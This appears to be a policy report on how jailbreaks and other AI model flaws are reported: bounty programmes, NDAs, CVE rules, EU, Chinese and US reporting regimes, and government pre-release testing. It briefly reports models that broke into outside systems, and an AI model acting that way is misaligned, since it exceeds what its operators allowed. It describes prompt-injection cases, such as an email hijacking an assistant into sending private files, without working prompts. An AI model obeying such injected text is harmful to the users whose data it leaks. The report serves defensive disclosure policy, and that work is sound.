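Most public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, would not accept the teacher's report. Anthropic's main bounty covers its infrastructure and code, not what its models write. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March for problems such as hostile text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists Google as accepting some attacks on models, including theft and the extraction of training data, but not jailbreaks. It lists Meta as accepting only privacy and security issues.

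Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, in closed programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000, and OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. Applicants to either must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's NDA forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks, even repaired ones, without the company's consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, findings and communications under NDA.

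After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much better, although it pays nothing.

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can report | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Anyone who accepts the rules | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks, biology | Accepted applicants | Only with consent, even after a fix |
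| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, once they agree the timing |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, biology | Accepted applicants | NDA |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that someone who finds a biological or chemical jailbreak outside these programmes has nowhere safe to report it. That slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks. But Longpre and Appel argue that an address isn't enough, because finders also need to be able to stay anonymous and track the fix.

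### Who decides whether a flaw counts

The developer normally decides whether a report is valid and how serious it is, and these programmes set no deadline for fixing a jailbreak. The developer also has reasons to play a report down. A serious jailbreak is embarrassing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help somebody sue the company for negligence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Even with those contacts, he finds that companies listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs.

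Cattell and colleagues propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure, with an independent panel to hear appeals. Every developer would first publish a model card stating what its system is for (the intent) and which known problems it doesn't plan to fix (the scope). Heron's developer would check that the teacher's samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour violates the card. It could ask for more data, or reject the report because the samples were unrepresentative. The teacher could appeal a rejection to the panel, which could ask for the developer's own test results and examine them in confidence, so the company wouldn't have to publish them to defend itself. If the panel sided with the teacher, the developer would have to start fixing the flaw. The reporting system would keep the 200 questions and rerun them on later versions, because retraining can bring an old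 flaw back.

This scheme's weakness is that the developer writes the card. If Heron's card never mentioned endings, the teacher would have no case. Cattell and colleagues would therefore include any sufficiently common use of a general-purpose model, even if the card doesn't list it, but they don't specify how common it would have to be.

Software makers can rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI developers had no shared scale when the Amazon report arrived, which made it harder for Anthropic and the government to agree on what it meant. Anthropic has since drafted one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Assessors score four things:

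- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

They add up the scores to get a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. The Amazon finding would probably rate at or near the bottom, because Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The scale thus favours the argument Anthropic made in its own defence, though that argument is reasonable.

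A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the fourth criterion, so a responsible finder may get a lower rating than one who posts the same jailbreak online. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a bad basis for paying rewards.

### Why jailbreaks don't get CVE numbers

The CVE system mostly leaves out model flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. A machine-learning model can occasionally qualify, as an email filter made by Proofpoint did in 2019. OpenAI (2025), which can issue CVE numbers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks and, generally, flaws it can fix on its own servers. A working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most AI issues arise in the applications around models rather than in the models.

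NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the practice of not assigning CVE numbers to models. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses, and that a number that only records that a model can be jailbroken would help nobody. It allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify and avoid the specific compromised file. The argument works well for weaknesses that all models share, but less well for a jailbreak that succeeds against only some versions, since customers would want to know which version they have. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate catalogue for such cases, Common Flaws and Exposures.

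OpenAI and Anthropic recently gained temporary authority to issue more CVE numbers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The authority covers only flaws that their models discover in certain software, not flaws in the models themselves. It comes from the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which will run for six months before a review.

### Warning other developers

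The teacher found the same flaw in another company's model, but Heron's developer has no routine duty to warn that company. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected company and promises never to restrict them from doing so. But the NDA in Anthropic's biology programme may prevent a finder from warning a rival that a jailbreak also works on its model, even though universal jailbreaks are the ones most worth sharing.

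*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends a Disclosure Coordination Center that would forward each report to everyone who might have to act, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would set an embargo and consider requests to extend it. The public would learn of the flaw once the embargo ended.

FLARE-AI already does part of this job. The teacher could fill in one form, select both developers, and send them the same machine-readable report. By default the tool stores nothing on its servers, so there is no central collection of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. Several organisations, including CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face, worked with the researchers on distributing reports. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster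 repairs.

Developers can also warn each other directly. Anthropic called for such a process in an early post, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether or how quickly a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

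### The case for limits

Developers have argued that jailbreaks don't suit bug bounties. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty page on Bugcrowd said that safety issues were not discrete bugs with a direct fix and needed broader research. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. This is a fair description of jailbreaks in general, but Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report in less than three weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Developers also need to know about flaws that will take years to fix fully.

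The volume of reports is a better reason for caution. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-assisted discovery, where participants described a flood of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated flaws in ordinary software. Developers who accept jailbreak reports from anyone would probably face the same problem. They can deal with much of it by requiring evidence. Anthropic, for example, requires a working demonstration and closes AI-written reports that are false or theoretical. The automatic checks that Cattell and colleagues propose would also help.

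A safe harbour could also protect attackers, who may claim to be researchers once the company notices them. Anthropic's biology programme reduces this problem by giving accepted testers separate access to the model for authorised testing only. A developer could offer similar access to many more people, though checking their identities would cost money and exclude those who want to stay anonymous.

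Developers are justified in keeping dangerous details from attackers before they fix a flaw, and to some extent afterwards, because a variant of the jailbreak may still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and their proposed NDA would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. But it would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's cyber programme has no NDA, which suggests that permanent silence isn't necessary for cyber jailbreaks. Developers have a stronger case for it in biology, where leaked information could remain dangerous long after they fix the model.

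## Should developers report unpatched flaws to governments?

A developer that knows about a flaw can tell the government before a fix exists. Officials who hear early can warn the hospitals or power companies that depend on the faulty product, and can press a slow maker to fix it sooner. But they can also use the flaw for hacking, or someone could steal the report from them.

For years the US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows with a tool called EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many users hadn't installed it.

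Governments still get hacked. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) mentions recent breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) refers to accusations that Chinese state-backed groups broke into the Treasury in 2024 and 2025. Neither article mentions the theft of vulnerability reports, but the Treasury now helps run the American clearinghouse for them.

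In the earlier loss formula, a rediscovery rate of 0.01 a day and a fix on day 45 gave an expected loss of 8.8. If telling a government adds a leak rate of 0.005 a day, a number chosen only for illustration, the loss rises to 12.3. To offset that increase, the government would have to bring the fix forward by about a week. Warning defenders could also offset it, if they can act before the patch arrives.

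### How American officials decide whether to keep a flaw

When a US agency finds or buys a previously unknown flaw, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the current charter in November 2017.

1. The agency submits the flaw to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
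2. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to respond.
3. If they disagree and can't settle it among themselves, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

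The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the harm it could do, considering how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the same flaw. AI models have probably raised that likelihood, h in the formula, since 2017. A yearly review looks slow if attackers can rediscover a flaw within weeks.

Outsiders can't easily judge the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed, but didn't say whether it had used them first. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that 39 flaws were disclosed in fiscal year 2023, but not how many were kept secret.

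The process also gives little protection to a developer that reports a flaw in its own model. It determines whether the government will tell the maker about the flaw, but in this case the maker already knows. The developer needs a separate promise that nobody will use the flaw while it works on a repair.

### The European and Chinese rules

The EU and China have made reporting compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026, and China's rules on network product vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) gives the fullest account of the Chinese system. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the European procedure.

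| | EU, Article 14 | China, 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of connected hardware and software on the EU market | Makers of network products, and network operators |
| What triggers a report | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, or a severe security incident | Discovery of a flaw |
| First deadline | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 48 hours after discovery |
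| First recipient | A national incident response team and, normally, ENISA | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Who else receives it | Response teams in other countries where the product is available; market regulators as needed | Ministry of Public Security; the national response centre, CNCERT/CC |
| Telling other people | The maker must inform affected users | No publication before a patch without coordinating with the maker and the ministry; no proof-of-concept code |
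| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Fines or other administrative penalties |

What triggers a report matters more than whether the deadline is 24 or 48 hours. In Europe, the maker reports a flaw only when somebody is already exploiting it, so the authorities don't learn of most flaws that are still secret. In China, the maker must also report flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, so the ministry learns of flaws that work against everybody and that nobody has started defending against.

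The European rules also require more detail at each stage of reporting. The early warning needs little more than the names of the maker and the product, a title and the type of event. In the 72-hour notice, the maker must describe the general nature of the flaw and of the attack, along with any measures that it or its users can take. It must give a full description only in the final report, which is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

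ENISA opened its reporting platform on the day the duty to report began. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version works only in English, and companies have to enter each event by hand in a web form. A company that picks the wrong national team may have to submit again. The platform will accept voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, in a later phase, and the organisations that look after open-source software don't have to report until December 2027. ENISA has up to two years to produce its first report on trends, so it's too early to judge whether the rule improves security.

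### Which AI products the rules cover

EU lawmakers wrote Article 14 for products, so it seems to cover some AI services and not others. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the law covers software people install, such as phone apps, and any remote processing that the maker designed and the product needs to function. A developer's own chatbot app therefore seems to be covered, along with the model on the developer's servers. But Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* notes that standalone cloud services generally aren't covered. That probably excludes a model that customers reach only through a website or a programming interface, even if it is the same model that a covered app uses.

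A business that builds an app on another company's general-purpose model probably doesn't have to report that model's flaws either. In Mondaq's example, an insurer must report an incident that affects its own app, but not one at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the app.

The kind of flaw matters too. An incident is severe if it threatens the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of important data or functions, or lets malicious code in. An email that hijacks an AI assistant and makes it send private files to a stranger would clearly qualify. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a chemical weapon does neither, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it needn't report the jailbreak, even if criminals are using it.

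The Chinese definition of a network product may be easier to apply to a hosted model. The law firm Linklaters quotes it as covering systems that process information as part of a network. The Chinese duty also seems to cover flaws a company finds in other people's software. In 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and privately told the volunteers who maintain it, as good practice required. The Washington think tank the Atlantic Council reports that the ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently for not telling the ministry promptly. A Chinese developer whose model found a similar flaw would therefore have reason to report it promptly to the ministry as well as to the software's maintainers.

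### Where the Chinese reports go

Cary and Del Rosso used official documents and membership lists to trace where the reports go. The ministry must pass them to CNCERT/CC, which runs its own database and shares data with partner organisations. These include Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. An intelligence service can therefore see reports that companies had to file for defensive reasons.

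It's harder to show that anyone has used the reported flaws in attacks. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft found that Chinese groups were using more zero-day flaws and considered the new rules a likely cause, but they concede that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws from a hacking contest. This suggests that the police ministry collects flaws that others may want for attacks, though these came from a contest, not the compulsory reports. China's foreign ministry replied that the reporting rules are meant to prevent leaks.

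There are also signs that defenders lost out. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but in 2022 it published ten. CNCERT/CC may have been waiting for patches before publishing more. However, at least one foreign company that reported flaws in its own products told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports of other people's findings in return, and that reports from China had fallen sharply.

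Their most quoted figure, at least 1,955 flaws a year going to the Ministry of State Security, concerns a separate database. It is the sum of the quotas that 151 partner companies must meet, so it measures how many flaws the ministry requires rather than how many it receives.

Cary and Del Rosso see a defensive use for the Chinese system. If security companies can read the reports, they can write rules that detect an attack before a patch exists. But Cary and Del Rosso advise the US against copying the system. They argue that the American government has neither the authority nor the means to defend private networks, and that makers were already fixing flaws in about nine days.

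The nine-day figure comes from 2018 and 2019 and no longer describes the flaws that AI models are finding. As of November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. An early warning is more useful when the fix takes months. But if Anthropic had sent all those reports to a government, the government's file would still contain up to 4,458 unpatched flaws from one company, which would make it a more attractive target for theft.

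### The objections to the European rule

Security experts raised the same worry before the EU adopted its law. In October 2023, 56 of them, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf of Google, signed an open letter, according to SC Media. The letter, reproduced in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unfixed flaws, which they could use for surveillance or lose to hackers. The signatories also feared that makers would become less willing to hear from researchers if each report triggered a series of notices to government agencies.

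They wanted the duty removed or changed in four ways, and the final law partly reflects their requests. They asked for an exemption for good-faith research, and the law covers only exploitation by a malicious actor. They asked that makers report a flaw only after a fix is public, and within 72 hours of its release. The EU kept the 24-hour warning but postponed the full description until a remedy is available. They also wanted an international disclosure standard as the baseline and an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, but Article 14 contains no such ban.

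The EU addresses the fear of leaks mainly by allowing delays. The national team that first receives a report can hold it back from other countries on security grounds. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance page says that the Commission specified the conditions in a delegated act of 11 December 2025. In exceptional cases, the maker can also mark its 72-hour notice so that ENISA initially sees only part of it. One permitted reason for doing so is that sharing would harm the essential interests of the country that first receives the report. These restrictions reduce the risk that another country leaks the flaw, but they might also help a government that wants to keep the flaw to itself.

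Postponing the technical details helps less than it did in 2023. The signatories pointed out that a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. Today someone with much less skill can ask a capable model to look for the flaw in the named product.

### Gold Eagle, the voluntary alternative

The US has chosen a voluntary system. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Mondaq lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration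 hadn't specified at launch which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

CISA gave more detail in August, when it described Gold Eagle as software that sorts AI-generated reports before they reach its existing disclosure programme. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* and an account of CISA's methods, Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), together give roughly this sequence:

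1. Someone submits a flaw that an AI model has found. People with ordinary reports keep using VINCE, the online platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for CISA and CERT/CC.
2. Gold Eagle checks whether the report is valid and removes duplicates.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE.
4. An analyst puts the finder in touch with the maker and asks the maker to confirm the flaw. A laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.
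5. The maker works on a fix. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the maker, the finder and the agency to publish at the same time.

Removing duplicates could save a lot of work. If five companies' models find the same flaw in a free program, its maintainers would get only one report. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would be valuable "if it is executed well". She doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and thinks reports could wait weeks or months. A report that waits two months would miss Anthropic's planned deadlines of 30 and 45 days, and the flaw could become public before an analyst read the report. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay of CISA says that the platform is being prepared for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI doing the first sorting. He thinks that most vulnerabilities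 "can be safely ignored", so speed matters mainly for the few others.

Moussouris also objects, as the letter's signatories did in 2023, that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target". A voluntary scheme reduces this risk only by receiving fewer reports. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most finders to report flaws to the maker first and to use Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination. That would keep the store smaller, but it would still contain some of the most dangerous flaws.

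Companies considering joining Gold Eagle also face legal uncertainty. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects those who share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action, and keeps what they share confidential. Before the Act's expiry date of 30 September 2026, Mondaq warned that Congress might not renew it in time and that it might not fully cover Gold Eagle. Mondaq suggested contracts as a possible substitute for the Act's protections. A developer without such a contract would need a lawyer's opinion before sending its first report.

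Protection from regulators matters particularly to AI companies. The export controls that followed Amazon's report on Fable 5, whether or not they were justified, gave other developers a reason to hesitate before voluntarily reporting problems.

Officials have also left open what the government may do with the flaws. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, which hacks foreign targets and serves as the secretariat of the equities process. Neither the order nor the launch statement bars the NSA from taking a flaw reported to Gold Eagle and using it while the maker is working on the patch. A short written ban would not hinder defenders, and it would give people who find flaws more reason to trust the scheme.

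### Which rule would suit a jailbreak?

None of these systems was built for weaknesses in AI models. Gold Eagle's order covers "software vulnerabilities". CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a broader statutory definition, which covers any attribute of hardware, software or a process that could help defeat a security control. The same statute defines security controls as those that protect computer systems and their data. A jailbreak defeats a safeguard, but a safeguard such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't protect computer systems or their data.

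If a government extended one of these rules to models, it would have to choose whether developers report every flaw, only those that attackers have exploited, or only those with a fix. The table shows how many unfixed flaws the government would know about under each option, using a hypothetical developer. The developer confirms 40 serious jailbreaks a month, attackers use four of them, and a fix takes three months on average. The last column assumes instead that a quarter of the jailbreaks, exploited or not, never get a durable fix.

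| Rule | Live flaws on file if all get fixed | Live flaws on file after two years if a quarter never do |
|---|---|---|
| Every flaw | 120 | 330 |
| Exploited flaws only | 12 | 33 |
| Flaws with a fix only | 0 | 0 |

A government's file of unpatched flaws in ordinary software stops growing once fixes keep pace with reports, but a file of jailbreaks may never stop growing. The Chinese reporting rule therefore looks even worse for AI models than for software. Most of the reports would also be of little use to officials, since only the developer can change a hosted model.

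The 2023 signatories' rule keeps unpatched flaws out of the government's file, which is attractive where patches are quick. For AI models, though, it would hide the worst cases. In the example, the government would never learn of 240 jailbreaks that nobody could fix, including 24 that attackers were using. With an open-weight model, the government might never learn of any jailbreaks, because no fix reaches every copy.

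Reporting exploited flaws seems the best starting point. If attackers already have a jailbreak, a leak from the government does less additional harm, and officials can warn agencies and companies that rely on the safeguard. But the European definition would need to include attacks that get a model to give dangerous help, as well as those that compromise data. The developer would also have to notice the attack, which it can do on its own servers but usually not when someone runs a downloaded copy of the model.

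For a few flaws, waiting for proof of exploitation is too risky. If a universal jailbreak gives reliable help with biological weapons, the first proof could be an attack. A reporting rule could also cover flaws above a high severity level that remain unfixed after a set number of days. Severity could perhaps be rated on a scale like the one Anthropic drafted for cyber jailbreaks. The developer could report what the jailbreak makes possible and which versions it affects, and keep the working prompt on its own systems for officials to inspect there. Someone who stole the report would get some help from learning that a weakness exists, but would still have to find the jailbreak.

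Officials would need the prompt that gets past a safeguard only if they meant to retest that safeguard, and even then they often wouldn't need to keep a copy. Some flaws are also very valuable to spies. A hidden instruction that hijacks a foreign ministry's AI assistant could be as useful to them as a flaw in the ministry's mail server. Reports should therefore go to an agency that has no hacking mission and no power to pass them to one that does.

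## What do American developers show the government voluntarily?

The largest American developers have agreed to let government officials test their models before release, although no federal law requires it. Officials who receive only reports depend on what a developer has noticed and chosen to pass on. If they test a model themselves, they may find weaknesses that the developer missed while there is still time to object.

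### From the 2023 promises to the CAISI agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made promises to the Biden White House, with no penalties for breaking them. They said they would have both insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks with governments, and publish what the models could and couldn't do.

President Biden made part of this compulsory in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company had to describe the training, how it protected the weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological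 sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, then a new body within the Commerce Department, access to their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its main work of testing models for risks from hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons stayed largely the same.

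In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the model refused every dangerous request, testers would learn little about what it could do for someone who jailbroke it or stole the weights. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers. The government therefore gets more than any system card gives the public, but a leak of a model with weakened safeguards would also do more harm.

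CAISI's position is less secure than these agreements suggest. Tom's Hardware notes that it has no permanent basis in law, and that officials pushed out one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because of his past work at Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office. Developers that share unreleased models with CAISI as a technical body may be less comfortable doing so if its staff also answer to the president's aides.

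### What the June 2026 order asks for

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which also set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Section 3, in the text published by the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a second route for voluntary access:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
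3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the partners get the model. Some press accounts, such as tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Axios, instead say they end at the public release. The difference matters to a company planning a launch, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public release. Before the new process existed, the government previewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for about a month and selected companies then had it for 13 days, so the public waited roughly six weeks.

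The new threshold also differs from Biden's in using a benchmark instead of a count of computing operations. A company can count operations before training starts, so it knows whether a rule will apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that cheap additional training can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold. A benchmark measures the ability itself, but a developer may not know the result until it has spent most of the money. The order's benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent help with biological weapons wouldn't be covered, though CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements.

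The order calls for rules to protect the models the government receives, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, untrustworthy insiders and how officials may use the models. Restrictions on use are particularly important because the NSA would get early access to some of the best hacking tools.

Section 3 ends with a statement that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement for government permission to release a model. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement through this order anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. But the statement covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

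An earlier draft, leaked in May, would have given the government 90 days, but Trump decided not to sign it. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says this was because the draft was too regulatory, and that the shorter review was the only major change in the final version. The cut to 30 days therefore looks like a concession to the president's objection. The shorter review is easier for a company to accept when its rivals release new models every few months, but it gives testers a third of the time.

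### A framework that few people have read

A White House official confirmed to CBS News that officials had finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but didn't describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August the administration briefed a handful of companies and told them it wouldn't publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

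Accounts differ on how much the leading developers knew beforehand. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before the briefing, while tportal reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview.

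The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the administration in a letter to publish the framework, and a coalition of groups from the left and right made the same demand. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't released it in September. It was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before release and has its own agreement with Microsoft.

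The administration has a good reason to keep the framework's benchmark questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign hackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA most. That reason doesn't explain why it can't publish the timetable, the rules for choosing partners or the grounds for delaying a release. A White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to publish something just because it isn't classified. That is true, but it isn't a reason to withhold these parts of the framework.

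### The White House Accord

The administration was more open about its next agreement. On 29 September, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

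1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

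The auditors' findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish them or show them to the government, so the Accord adds checks within each company but very little disclosure. A director who learns of a serious weakness can press the chief executive to fix it, but customers, CAISI and rivals with the same weakness may never hear of it.

The Accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

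| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have to hire them a month before the standards they will audit are due, and the board committees could hold their first reviews before any audit is complete. The roadmaps are the only item on the list that the companies have to announce.

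Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law.

### How voluntary is it?

A developer's cooperation is voluntary only if it can refuse without being punished. Two episodes in June 2026 give reason to doubt that it can.

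On 12 June, after the Amazon researchers' report about Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The letter covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

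Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter was also new in treating an AI model itself as a controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

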